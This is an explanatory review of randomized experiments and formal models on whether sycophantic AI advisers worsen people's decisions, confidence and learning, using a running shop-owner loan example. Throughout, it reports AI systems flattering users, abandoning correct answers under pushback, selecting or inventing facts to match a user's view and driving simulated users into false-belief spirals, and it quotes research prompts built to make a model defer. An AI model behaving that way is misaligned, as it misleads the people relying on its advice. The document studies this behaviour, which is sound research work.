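# Do Agreeable AI Advisers Worsen People's Decisions? Evidence from Randomized Experiments

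## What the question is and what would count as an answer

AI sycophancy is the tendency of an AI assistant to fit its answers, arguments or praise to what the user already believes or wants, beyond what the evidence supports. Most early research on it measured how often large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, side with the user. More recent experiments test whether people who take advice from an agreeable chatbot make worse decisions than they would have made with a franker one or alone.

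Suppose a shop owner is considering a loan to open a second branch. She describes her finances to a chatbot, asks whether to borrow, and says she is inclined to do it. This inclination is her initial leaning, the choice she favours before receiving any advice. An agreeable assistant, one built, prompted or trained to side with the user more than the evidence warrants, praises the plan and lists reasons to borrow. A candid assistant is instructed to judge the plan on its merits and to disagree when the facts call for it. It might warn her that the repayments would take most of the first branch's profit, or it might tell her to go ahead, since it has no instruction to oppose her. A default assistant has no instruction about agreeableness and represents the chatbot she already has on her phone.

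A default assistant is already somewhat sycophantic. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) ran one OpenAI model under several sets of instructions. On one standard test, it agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time with no special instruction, 54.8% when told to put accuracy first, and 89.5% when told to put agreement first. An experiment that compares an agreeable assistant with a default one is therefore comparing a lot of sycophancy with a moderate amount.

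### Sycophancy, warmth and being right

Dictionaries define a sycophant partly by motive. In the definitions that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) collected, the flatterer usually wants something from a person with power. AI researchers mostly define sycophancy by behaviour alone. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), for instance, defines it as "excessive agreement or flattery". The word "excessive" makes this definition difficult to apply, because a researcher needs some idea of what the assistant should have answered to judge whether it agreed too much.

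Sycophantic agreement is easy to define for factual questions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) defines it as agreeing with a user's claim when the claim is false. If the claim is true, the agreement is genuine. For example, a chatbot is being sycophantic if it answers 5 to a user who believes that 18 − 12 = 5. Praise is a separate behaviour, because "You are fantastic" can accompany a right or wrong answer.

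The shop owner's question has no known *t*. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, get around this problem by comparing each model with itself. They asked each model 30 times, in neutral terms, whether an everyday practice was good or bad, and kept the topic only if at least 80% of the answers agreed. Then they opened a new conversation in which the user stated the opposite preference without arguing for it. They counted a reversal as sycophancy, and the reversal rate ranged from 5% to 56% across 17 models. This strict test misses milder cases, such as a chatbot that already favoured the loan and then encourages the user too strongly.

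The condition that the user gives no argument matters because, as *BASIL* (2025) points out, a user's remark can contain real evidence, and then a changed answer may be a rational update. If the shop owner mentions that the landlord next door has just halved the rent, a good adviser should probably move towards her view.

Politeness is different from sycophancy. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, use the example of a user who likes a poem that the model would otherwise judge to be bad. The model can acknowledge what the user sees in the poem and still call it flawed, or it can curtly call the poem good against its own judgment. Common measures of sycophancy confuse courtesy with agreement. Isley and colleagues had a model rewrite comments telling people that they were in the wrong, so that the comments engaged more with those people's views. The rewrites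 kept the original verdict in 97.9% of cases, yet they scored as markedly more sycophantic. An experiment that softens both the tone and the verdict therefore cannot show which one changed the user's mind.

Warmth can also exist without sycophancy, although in practice the two tend to occur together. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained for warmth agreed with users' false beliefs more often than the original models did, which raised their error rate by 11 percentage points when users expressed such beliefs. Rehani and colleagues found that people who rated a chatbot as more sycophantic also tended to rate it as more empathetic.

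### Four outcomes

Decision quality is how close a decision comes to a standard that researchers fix in advance, such as a correct answer, an expert ranking, a payoff or a later result. For the shop owner, a natural standard would be profit after loan repayments, measured a year or two later. But one shop's profit is weak evidence of whether the decision was good, because a sensible loan can go bad if the council digs up the road, and a reckless one can still turn out to be profitable. So researchers compare averages over many people or use tasks with known answers.

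Many decisions, such as how much money to share with a stranger, have no right answer. For these, researchers can still measure whether advice brings people with opposite initial leanings closer together (convergence) or drives them further apart (divergence). Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured this in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, with 1,500 participants and 30 kinds of economic choice. If chatbots merely pushed people further toward their initial leanings, we would expect divergence. But convergence doesn't necessarily mean that decisions improved, since advice can also bring two people together on a bad choice.

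How often people follow an assistant's advice does not measure the quality of their decisions. *Cognitive Performance Under AI Advice* (Mizrak, Karakaya and Vatansever Durmaz, 2026) distinguishes two errors: overreliance, which is following advice when it is wrong, and underreliance, which is rejecting advice when it is right. The rate at which people follow advice does not show how often they make either error. In an experiment reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), about three quarters of the people who discussed a personal problem with a chatbot later reported following its advice, and their long-term well-being was no better than that of people who had chatted about hobbies. If a chatbot recommends the loan that a shop owner already wanted, an observer cannot tell whether the owner followed the advice or ignored it. Careful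 experiments therefore record people's initial leaning before the conversation starts.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated person is 80% confident, they are right about 80% of the time. Agreement could damage calibration without changing the decision. The shop owner might borrow either way, but after an hour of encouragement she is so sure of success that she keeps no cash in reserve. Higher confidence alone does not establish harm, because it is appropriate when accuracy has risen too. Researchers therefore need to measure both. The experiment in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) recorded whether participants discovered a rule and, separately, how their confidence changed.

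Learning is what a person can do afterwards without help. A student who produces a perfect answer with a chatbot open may have learned nothing. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) measured learning by how often pupils in five British secondary schools solved new problems on later topics. The equivalent for the shop owner is whether she would judge the next loan offer better on her own.

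Satisfaction, meaning how much users like and trust an assistant and want to use it again, is a fourth outcome, and it cannot stand in for the other three. People usually rate advice before they know how it turned out, when agreement is pleasant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an example. In April 2025, the company tested a ChatGPT update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and launched it even though some expert testers were uneasy. The update turned out to be noticeably more sycophantic, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. Satisfaction is still worth measuring, because an adviser can't help people who don't want to consult it. But it does not always track results. In an email-writing task, Naveed and Fain found that users were less satisfied with the accuracy-first assistant, although the quality of the final emails did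 not differ significantly.

### How an experiment isolates the effect

Shop owners who seek out a flattering chatbot may already be bolder than other shop owners. If their second branches fail more often, that boldness could be the cause. When shop owners are randomly assigned an assistant, the groups are alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. Any later difference too large to be luck then comes from the assistant.

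To test whether an agreeable adviser leads to worse decisions than no adviser, an experiment needs a no-advice control, a randomly chosen group that decides without any assistant. Comparing agreeable and candid advisers is not enough, because the two comparisons can give different results. Conlon and Schwardmann, for example, found that extra sycophancy weakened the convergence in choices that their default chatbot produced, but did not push choices significantly further apart than they were with no chat.

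Control groups also differ in what they receive. In the well-being experiment, the control group still talked to a chatbot, but about hobbies. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) randomized 640 business owners in Kenya and gave half of them an AI adviser over WhatsApp. The other half got an online business training guide, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, so the experiment compares AI advice with a modest alternative rather than with no help.

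Preregistration means that researchers file a dated plan, with their hypotheses, sample and analysis, before they collect the data. An experiment on advice can record 20 outcomes. At the usual 5% threshold, one of them on average will look significant even if the assistant has no effect, and a plan stops researchers from presenting that one as their original hypothesis. The registry entry for *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, for example, specifies 40 multiple-choice questions, an AI response on 30 of them, and random variation in whether the AI is correct and whether it agrees with the respondent. Researchers can also label some outcomes in the plan as exploratory, and results on those deserve less weight until someone replicates them.

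To compare results measured on different scales, researchers often express effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how spread out results are. Suppose monthly profits across a group of shops have an SD of $500. An adviser that raises profits by $100 then has an effect of 0.2 SD. If profits follow a bell curve, that moves an average shop from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. But 0.2 SD on a quiz and 0.2 SD of a family's income do not matter equally, and a $100 gain is more SDs if the shops' profits are very similar.

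### Where the evidence sits

In a laboratory experiment, participants come to a room where researchers control nearly everything they see. In an online experiment, they take part on their own devices, often through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. The researchers usually supply the task. Some online experiments use incentivized choices, which change how much money the participant or someone else receives. A field experiment randomizes people making decisions that matter in their own lives or work, in the setting where they normally make them.

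*Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026), a work on social media research, describes how methods that maximize realism often give up reproducibility or independence from the company that runs the platform, while tightly controlled methods remove the dynamics researchers wanted to study. A similar trade-off probably applies to chatbots, where the company can test a new version on its own users and outsiders generally have to build a substitute.

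We can sort most of the evidence by whether the researchers varied how agreeable the assistant was or only whether people had one, and by whether people worked on a task online or made a decision in their own lives.

| | Online task | Real-life decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Agreeableness varied** | Conlon and Schwardmann: default chatbot against a more sycophantic one, 30 kinds of economic choice | No clear example that measures decision quality |
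| **Only access varied** | Conlon and Schwardmann: default chatbot against no chatbot, same choices | Otis and colleagues: AI business adviser against a training guide, with revenues and profits as outcomes |

The shop owner's question falls in the cell that has no example. Randomized studies that vary agreeableness while people make real decisions are very rare. The Kenyan experiment comes close because it followed real businesses, but every owner in the AI group had the same adviser, so it cannot separate the effect of agreement from the effect of having advice. An online experiment can separate the two, but only for choices that take minutes and put little at risk.

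*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest case, a three-week experiment that assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed matters from their own lives, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The main outcomes were feelings and attitudes, such as feeling understood and intellectual humility, and did not include whether anyone's decision turned out well.

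*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (Globerson, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) comes close to answering the question, but it tests challenge instead of agreement. In real summer entrepreneurship programmes, students who practised with simulated AI peers designed to challenge them wrote better business plans than students with standard AI tools. But the peers came with a system of business scenarios, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of being challenged. OpenAI's test of its April 2025 update also met some of the requirements, since it gave real users in their normal setting a version that proved more sycophantic, but the company measured ratings, preferences and usage rather than the quality of users' decisions.

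A project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology may supply some of the missing evidence. According to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, the researchers are randomizing participants and varying how much the assistant's answers bend the facts to suit the user and how much they flatter. In the last stage, the researchers plan to analyse how sycophancy affects the quality of people's decisions.

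## How researchers make an assistant agreeable or candid

Researchers studying agreeableness need assistants that differ in how readily they side with the user but not in what they know, so they usually start from one model. They can give it different instructions, train it further on different examples, or show participants some of its saved replies.

### Different instructions

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a model receives before a conversation begins, and users normally don't see it. Rewriting the prompt is the easiest way to change how agreeable an assistant is, but two prompts meant to produce "sycophancy" can differ a lot.

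Conlon and Schwardmann told both of their chatbots to have a friendly, concise conversation with someone about a decision. They made one more sycophantic by adding a single sentence to its instructions, asking it to help people "feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide". The added sentence contains no instruction to say anything false or to hold back objections.

In a 2025 preprint, Cheng and colleagues had participants discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Whatever the user had done, one version had to treat it as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The second version is better described as opposing than as candid. If a participant had skipped a friend's party because her child was ill, a candid assistant would probably tell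 her that she did nothing wrong, but this version had to find fault with her. The researchers left out a neutral assistant because people often read "neutral" replies as approval.

Naveed and Fain wrote prompts for three personas and added a baseline with no persona prompt:

- The objective persona had to judge claims on their merits, point out errors, and change its position only when the user gave a genuine reason.
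- The soft-sycophantic persona had to start with agreement, raise any concerns gently, and treat pushback as a strong reason to move towards the user's view.
- The hard-sycophantic persona had to defer to the user even against its own knowledge, under the rule "Never say the user is wrong."

Of these personas, the objective one is closest to a candid assistant. But its prompt also included instructions to be brief, praise less and admit uncertainty openly, so it differs from the baseline in more than its willingness to disagree.

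### Checking that the instructions worked

A manipulation check measures whether a treatment changed what the researchers meant to change. For theirs, Naveed and Fain ran all four personas through published benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The agreement rates given earlier, from 54.8% for the objective persona to 89.5% for the hard-sycophantic one, come from one of these benchmarks, the NLP Survey set. In it, the user states a view and the model then picks one of two answers, so a model that ignored the view would match it about half the time. The objective persona's rate suggests that it wasn't contrarian, because a contrarian assistant would have scored well below 50%.

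The other main results, in percent, were:

| | Objective | Baseline | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers on TruthfulQA after repeated pushback | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |
| Right answers on MMLU-Pro, with no pushback | 53.0 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Replies that validate the user | 50.1 | 78.4 | 94.3 | 94.3 |
| Replies that avoid direct disagreement | 54.4 | 81.1 | 90.8 | 90.5 |
| Replies that accept the user's assumptions | 20.3 | 50.5 | 58.8 | 71.6 |
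| Conflicts in which the model clears both sides | 19.4 | 24.6 | 40.7 | 62.7 |
| Feedback that is warmer after "I wrote" this | 64.4 | 79.5 | 81.1 | 80.8 |

The first two rows together show that the prompts left the model's knowledge roughly intact but changed whether it would stick to a right answer. The four personas scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge without mentioning any user opinion. In the TruthfulQA test, a simulated user kept arguing for a wrong answer, and the hard-sycophantic persona ended up right on fewer than one question in eleven. In two milder tests, the model wrongly changed between 3.0% (objective) and 9.7% (hard) of its answers when a user suggested a wrong answer, and between 4.2% and 15.4% when a user asked whether it was sure.

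The last row gives the share of cases in which a judge model found the feedback more positive when the user claimed to have written the work, where 50% would mean no effect. The baseline and the two sycophantic personas scored almost the same, which is a weakness in the treatment. If the same holds for emails, Naveed and Fain's writing experiment compared one candid assistant with three about equally flattering ones, so we can learn little from it about what extra sycophancy does to feedback.

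Conlon and Schwardmann measured how their chatbot behaved with the actual participants, which a benchmark can't do. They listed 201 considerations that bear on their 30 tasks and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, mark which ones the chatbot raised in each of 10,019 conversations. The baseline chatbot was 28.7 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if that consideration supported the user's leaning. With the extra sentence, the gap grew to 58.7 points, and the share of supporting considerations rose from 61.9% to 77.3%. Human raters who read a random subset mostly agreed with the model's markings.

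Participants also influence what a chatbot says, since someone who keeps talking about the upside will hear more about it. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore repeated the check on the chatbots' first replies to 60 fixed opening messages. The gaps were 23.4 and 66.2 points, so the participants did not cause the difference between the chatbots.

Conlon and Schwardmann also sent those messages to 102 other models. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the baseline chatbot, and all were less sycophantic than the more sycophantic chatbot. Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that their sycophantic assistant endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so the two experiments use "sycophantic" for quite different levels of agreeableness.

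Models also differ in how agreeable they are by default. Among the 17 models that Jiang and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash reversed its view to suit the user least often (about 5% of the time) and Mistral-7B most often (about 56%). An experiment that uses one model's default behaviour may therefore be a poor guide to another's.

### Training a model to be warm

Researchers can also change the model itself by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on chosen examples. Companies use fine-tuning to give their chatbots a personality. The main study of its side effects is *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, Nature, 2026).

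The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style. The instructions were to keep every factual detail while validating the user's feelings and writing as if to a trusted friend. The researchers then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

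The warm models made more mistakes on all four. Errors rose by 8.6 percentage points on the medical questions and 4.9 on trivia, with an average of 7.43. The rise was larger when the user stated a wrong belief (the 11 points mentioned earlier), and it reached 12.1 points when the user also expressed an emotion. (The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is well above the average effect in the paper's own analysis.)

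Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues needed to show that warmth caused the extra errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and unemotional. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. This is good evidence that training for warmth caused most of the extra errors, although the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways.

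Ibrahim and colleagues also tried asking for warmth in a system prompt instead of training the models to be warm. Accuracy again tended to fall, but the drop was smaller and less consistent across models and tasks. Both methods make it hard to study the effect of a kind tone by itself, especially training, because the kinder assistant may also be wrong more often. The study measured only the models' answers, and nobody made a decision based on them.

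### Scripted replies

When replies are written in advance, researchers can read them before participants do. Cheng and colleagues used this method in a separate experiment with 804 people. They took four posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, choosing cases in which the forum had blamed the poster but GPT-4o had not. GPT-4o's original reply was the sycophantic version. For the other version, they had GPT-4o argue in its usual style that the poster was in the wrong, using the forum's arguments. They then had it rewrite both replies in the tone of a close friend, which gave four replies per post and 16 in all.

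The critical reply here is more plausibly candid than the opposing assistant in the live chats, because it matched a verdict outsiders had already reached. Scripts also let researchers change one feature at a time. In a follow-up with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues showed the same replies and changed only whether participants believed a human or an AI had written them.

Using a script made the experiment less realistic, because participants judged somebody else's quarrel and could not argue with the reply. A script therefore can't reproduce an assistant giving up a right answer under pressure, as the hard-sycophantic persona did on TruthfulQA.

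### Separating what the assistant says from how it says it

Suppose the shop owner expects her second branch to sell $20,000 a month, but the evidence points to $12,000. An assistant could raise its estimate to $16,000 to please her, or it could tell her $12,000 and add that her plan is thoughtful and ambitious. In the MIT project that LaMontagne describes, Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo call the first behaviour numerical sycophancy and the second verbal sycophancy.

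If one assistant both inflates the forecast and offers praise, and the shop owner then borrows too much, we can't tell which was responsible. A developer trying to fix the assistant needs to know, because correcting the numbers while keeping the kind tone would work if the forecast caused the problem, but not if the praise did.

Researchers can separate the effects of flattery and false agreement by varying them independently, so that some people get only the flattery and others only the false agreement. The MIT researchers plan to do this and to record how confident people are at the start and whether they notice the sycophancy. LaMontagne describes the work as under way and gives no results.

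In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) assigned 224 people to discuss self-driving cars with one of four chatbots. The chatbot either moved towards the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides, and its tone was either complimentary or neutral. The main outcome was trust. Moving towards the user's view increased trust when the chatbot's tone was neutral but reduced it when the tone was complimentary, apparently because agreement and praise together seemed fake.

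An experiment with only two arms would probably have missed this, because comparing a flattering, agreeing chatbot with a neutral, balanced one mixes the effects of flattery and agreement, which can partly cancel out. The result also suggests that the most obviously flattering chatbot may not be the most persuasive, since quiet agreement is harder to notice. However, the result concerns trust rather than decision quality, and according to Conlon and Schwardmann's summary of the study, people's attitudes to self-driving cars barely changed.

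Of the advice experiments above, Cheng's scripted one separates content from tone most cleanly, and there the friendlier tone made no significant difference to how right people felt. Naveed and Fain acknowledge that their personas changed agreement and tone together. Conlon and Schwardmann's extra sentence also changed both, making the chatbot more agreeable and more flattering in all 30 tasks. Across their conversations, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. This suggests that content matters more, but the evidence is only correlational because they didn't randomize content and tone separately.

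### What the agreeable assistant is compared with

The choice of comparison group can change the answer even when the agreeable assistant stays the same. Suppose 60% of shop owners borrow after talking to an agreeable assistant. Suppose also that 55% borrow after talking to a default assistant, 50% with no advice, 45% after a candid assistant and 30% after an opposing one. These invented figures give four different "effects of sycophancy":

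| Comparison group | Difference | Question it answers | Experiment with this comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposing assistant | 30 points | How far apart do advisers with opposite fixed verdicts leave people? | Cheng and colleagues, live chats |
| Candid assistant | 15 points | What changes when the adviser stops judging the plan on its merits? | Naveed and Fain |
| No advice | 10 points | What does consulting an agreeable assistant do, compared with deciding alone? | Conlon and Schwardmann |
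| Default assistant | 5 points | What would more sycophancy do to people who already use a chatbot? | Conlon and Schwardmann; Naveed and Fain |

In this example, 20 of the 30 points in the top row come from the opposing assistant talking people out of loans they would otherwise have taken. In Cheng's live chats, people felt more in the right after the agreeable assistant than after the opposing one, but without a third group we can't tell how much of the gap came from agreement and how much from criticism.

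The 10-point difference from the no-advice group combines the effect of agreement with the effect of information, because even an agreeable assistant can do useful arithmetic or mention a cost that the shop owner forgot. Adding a candid group helps separate the two effects, because a candid assistant also supplies information.

An ideal experiment would therefore include at least an agreeable assistant, a candid one, a default one and a no-advice control. Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a candid assistant, and Naveed and Fain did not include a no-advice control. The three-week chatbot experiment described earlier came closer to this design, but it did not measure decision quality.

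## How agreement can improve or damage a decision

An agreeable assistant still disagrees with its users occasionally, and it often has information they lack. Its advice can therefore leave people better off than no advice, even if a candid assistant would have helped them more.

### A model with two options

This model is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose many shop owners must decide whether to borrow, and exactly one option is right for each of them. An owner's initial choice is right with probability *p*. She asks an assistant, which agrees with her with probability *a* if she is right and *b* if she is wrong. She keeps her choice if it agrees and switches with probability *s* if it disagrees.

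Advice helps an owner who was wrong, heard disagreement and switched. It hurts an owner who was right, heard disagreement and switched. The gain in accuracy over no advice is the difference between the probabilities of these two events:

gain = *s*[(1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) − *p*(1 − *a*)]

Suppose 600 of 1,000 owners start out right, and owners switch their choice after half of all disagreements with an assistant. A candid assistant agrees with 90% of the owners who are right and 20% of those who are wrong. It disagrees with 320 of the 400 who are wrong, and 160 of them switch to the right choice. It also disagrees with 60 of the 600 who are right, and 30 of them switch to the wrong one. That leaves 130 more owners right, which raises accuracy from 60% to 73%.

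An agreeable assistant might agree with 98% of the owners who are right and 70% of those who are wrong. It corrects 60 owners and misleads 6, which raises accuracy to 65.4%, higher than with no advice but lower than with a candid assistant.

The order reverses if the owners are experienced and start out right 95% of the time:

| | Owners right 60% of the time | Owners right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
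| No advice | 60% | 95% |
| Agreeable assistant | 65.4% | 94.8% |
| Candid assistant | 73% | 92.25% |

The candid assistant now has few mistakes to correct and many good decisions to spoil, so it lowers owners' accuracy by 2.75 percentage points. The agreeable one lowers it by 0.2 points, mostly because it rarely changes anyone's mind. With these numbers, the candid assistant is the better adviser for owners who are right less than about 86% of the time on their own, and it makes decisions worse for those who are right more than about 89% of the time.

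However, this reversal depends on experienced owners deferring to the assistant as often as novices do. When the candid assistant disagrees with an experienced owner, it is right only about 30% of the time. If she ignored its disagreement, as she should, its candour wouldn't harm her decisions. The harm arises when people rely too much on an adviser without realising that they know more than it does.

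In this model, an assistant that always agrees has no effect, because nobody changes their decision. Agreement can fail to help, but only mistaken disagreement can make a decision worse than it would have been without advice. This understates the harm agreeable assistants could do, because the model leaves out the main ways agreement itself could damage a decision.

### What the model leaves out

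Agreement can make people more confident without changing their choice. *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2008) found, in experiments with human opinions, that people judged more accurately when they used independent opinions but felt more confident when they used opinions that depended on one another and therefore agreed. An assistant that repeats the shop owner's view gives her a second opinion that depends on her own.

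Many choices are also a matter of degree. An owner who already planned to borrow might borrow $80,000 instead of $50,000 after an encouraging chat, but a model with only two options, borrowing or not borrowing, would show no change.

Agreement may also stop people from checking further. Suppose that owners are right 60% of the time at first, and that without advice they would recheck their accounts and catch a quarter of their mistakes, raising their accuracy to 70%. If agreement makes them skip this check but disagreement doesn't, they are right about 67% of the time with the agreeable assistant, which is worse than with no advice. The candid assistant still helps, raising accuracy to about 77%.

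In theory, an AI company can benefit from making its assistant agree with users even if nothing rewards agreement directly. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its assistant to look as reliable on every topic as the company advertises. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best by exaggerating the assistant's answers, because a well-informed source gives bolder estimates. But if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones, the company does best by shading some answers towards what users already believe, because users are then less likely to check them. Cheng and Reshidi assume this pattern of checking and don't measure whether real users follow it.

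### Users who allow for the slant

Someone who knows that a friend praises everything can discount the praise. Suppose an assistant's message to an owner equals the truth plus *k* times her leaning, where *k* is the size of the slant and her leaning is +1 if she is inclined to borrow and −1 if she is inclined not to. If she expects a slant of *k̂*, she subtracts *k̂* times her leaning from the message, which leaves an error of (*k* − *k̂*) times her leaning. If her expectation is correct, she recovers the truth no matter how large the slant is.

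Conlon and Schwardmann present a more realistic version in an appendix. Their assistant has only a noisy signal of the truth, and the user combines the corrected message with her own prior view. The error left after her correction therefore affects her choice only in proportion to the weight she puts on the advice. She puts less weight on it when the slant is unpredictable, because she can't tell whether an enthusiastic message reflects good prospects or an unusually sycophantic chatbot. So users can lose useful information to sycophancy even if they correct for it perfectly on average.

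The owner in the earlier example expects $20,000 a month, and a second owner expects only $4,000 from a similar branch. The evidence points to $12,000 for both. The assistant shifts its forecast by $4,000 towards each owner's view, so they hear $16,000 and $8,000. If both expect this slant, correct the forecast back to $12,000, and give it the same weight as their own view, their final estimates are also $16,000 and $8,000. The gap between their estimates therefore shrinks from $16,000 to $8,000.

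If the owners expect no slant, they end up at $18,000 and $6,000. Even these naive owners move closer to the evidence and to each other, although less than they should. They would end up further apart than they were without advice only if the slant exceeded their expectations by more than $8,000, half of the original gap.

Conlon and Schwardmann offer this model to explain why their default chatbot made choices converge across 30 tasks even though it was sycophantic. The model fits their finding that choices converged more among people who use AI at least weekly, since regular users have had more chances to learn how chatbots flatter. But those users also rated the conversations as more useful, so they may instead have given the advice more weight, which would increase convergence without any discounting.

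### Users who take selected examples at face value

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths start with a user who does not correct for the slant. Suppose the shop owner believes that second branches in her town do well and asks a chatbot for examples. A sycophantic chatbot looks for examples that fit her belief and names three successful branches. All three may be real, but the chatbot chose them because of what she had already said. If she treats them as a random sample of second branches, she will mistake them for three new pieces of evidence.

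The argument uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. A user who follows the rule gradually approaches the truth if the examples she sees are drawn at random from the world. But if the examples are generated from her own hypothesis and she treats them as random, she becomes more and more certain of that hypothesis, whether or not it is true. Averaged over many users with different starting guesses, the probability of each hypothesis stays the same, so the group learns nothing while its members grow more confident. Being wrong about where the examples came from is enough to cause this, even if no user is vain or biased.

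Batista and Griffiths tested this with 557 people, using a version of a classic psychology task in which participants try to discover the rule behind a sequence of three numbers. Everyone first saw 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2". In each of three rounds, participants stated a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot gave them a new sequence, so they saw only two more sequences before their final guess.

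The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions of the chatbot:

| Chatbot | How it chose the next sequence | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a preset list of random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To fit the true rule but break the participant's guess, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instruction about sequences, but told to validate the participant enthusiastically | 11.8% |
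| Confirming | To fit both the true rule and the participant's guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
| Default | No special instruction | 5.9% |

By contrast, average confidence rose by 9.5 points with the confirming chatbot and 5.4 with the default one, and fell by 20.6 with the disconfirming chatbot and 56.8 with the random one. The comparison is clearest among people who never found the rule, because any confidence they gained was misplaced. Their confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the disconfirming one.

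The evidence on confidence is stronger than the evidence on discovery. The researchers had planned to compare discovery between the confirming and disconfirming chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant. The default chatbot did significantly worse than the disconfirming one, but only on a one-sided test (p = 0.043). The difference between the default and random chatbots was much larger (23.6 points), but that comparison was exploratory. Dropout also differed between groups, with 16.1% of the random group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of the confirming group.

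The task is also unusually hard for people who look for confirmation. Every sequence that starts with an even number and increases by 2 also fits the true rule, so confirming examples can never reveal the mistake. A shop owner with a false belief is often better off, because a chatbot limited to true examples may struggle to find any that support it. The random chatbot also had an advantage that few real advisers have, since its list came from the correct rule.

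### How a conversation can spiral

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to long conversations. One motivating case is Eugene Torres, an accountant who began using a chatbot for office work and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe. The study consists of computer simulations, with no human participants.

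The simulated user starts out 50% sure of a true claim. In each of 100 rounds, she states an opinion, choosing each side with a probability equal to her current confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. When replying impartially, it reports one of them at random, and when replying sycophantically, it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make something up. A run counts as a catastrophic spiral if she ever becomes at least 99% sure that the claim is false.

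Among users who believe the chatbot is impartial, spirals are very rare if it is. They become significantly more common when only 10% of its replies are sycophantic, and their rate reaches 50% when all of its replies are. Fully sycophantic replies give the user no real information, so her early opinions determine which side she ends up on.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent facts reduces the spirals but doesn't eliminate them, as a calculation with the same numbers shows. When the user voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot reports a fact supporting it 40% of the time. A chatbot that always picks the more flattering of two true facts can do so 64% of the time. When the user is evenly split, 60% of the flattering chatbot's messages still point to the truth, the same as with an impartial one. But once her belief in the truth falls below about 29%, most of its messages push her further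 from it.

Chandra and colleagues also simulated an informed user, who knows how a sycophantic chatbot behaves but has to work out how often this one does it. She spirals far less often than an uninformed user. If the chatbot invents facts, her risk is significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic. The risk declines from 60% upwards because sycophancy that frequent is easy to detect. A chatbot that selects true facts to agree with her is harder to detect, and it misleads her more often than one that invents them.

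But her remaining risk must be small. The laws of probability imply that an ideal reasoner who starts at 50% and considers the right range of possibilities will reach 99% confidence in a falsehood in at most about 1 conversation in 99, averaged over that range. That could still be many people if a billion use chatbots, but the naive user's risk can be much higher, up to one in two.

### Do people correct for selection?

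The two accounts differ in whether they assume users know how the assistant chose what to tell them. Conlon and Schwardmann's user knows the typical slant and subtracts it. Batista and Griffiths's user mistakes selected examples for a random sample, which is like expecting no slant. The informed user in the spiral model falls between them, because she knows the slant exists but must estimate its size from the same messages that may be misleading her.

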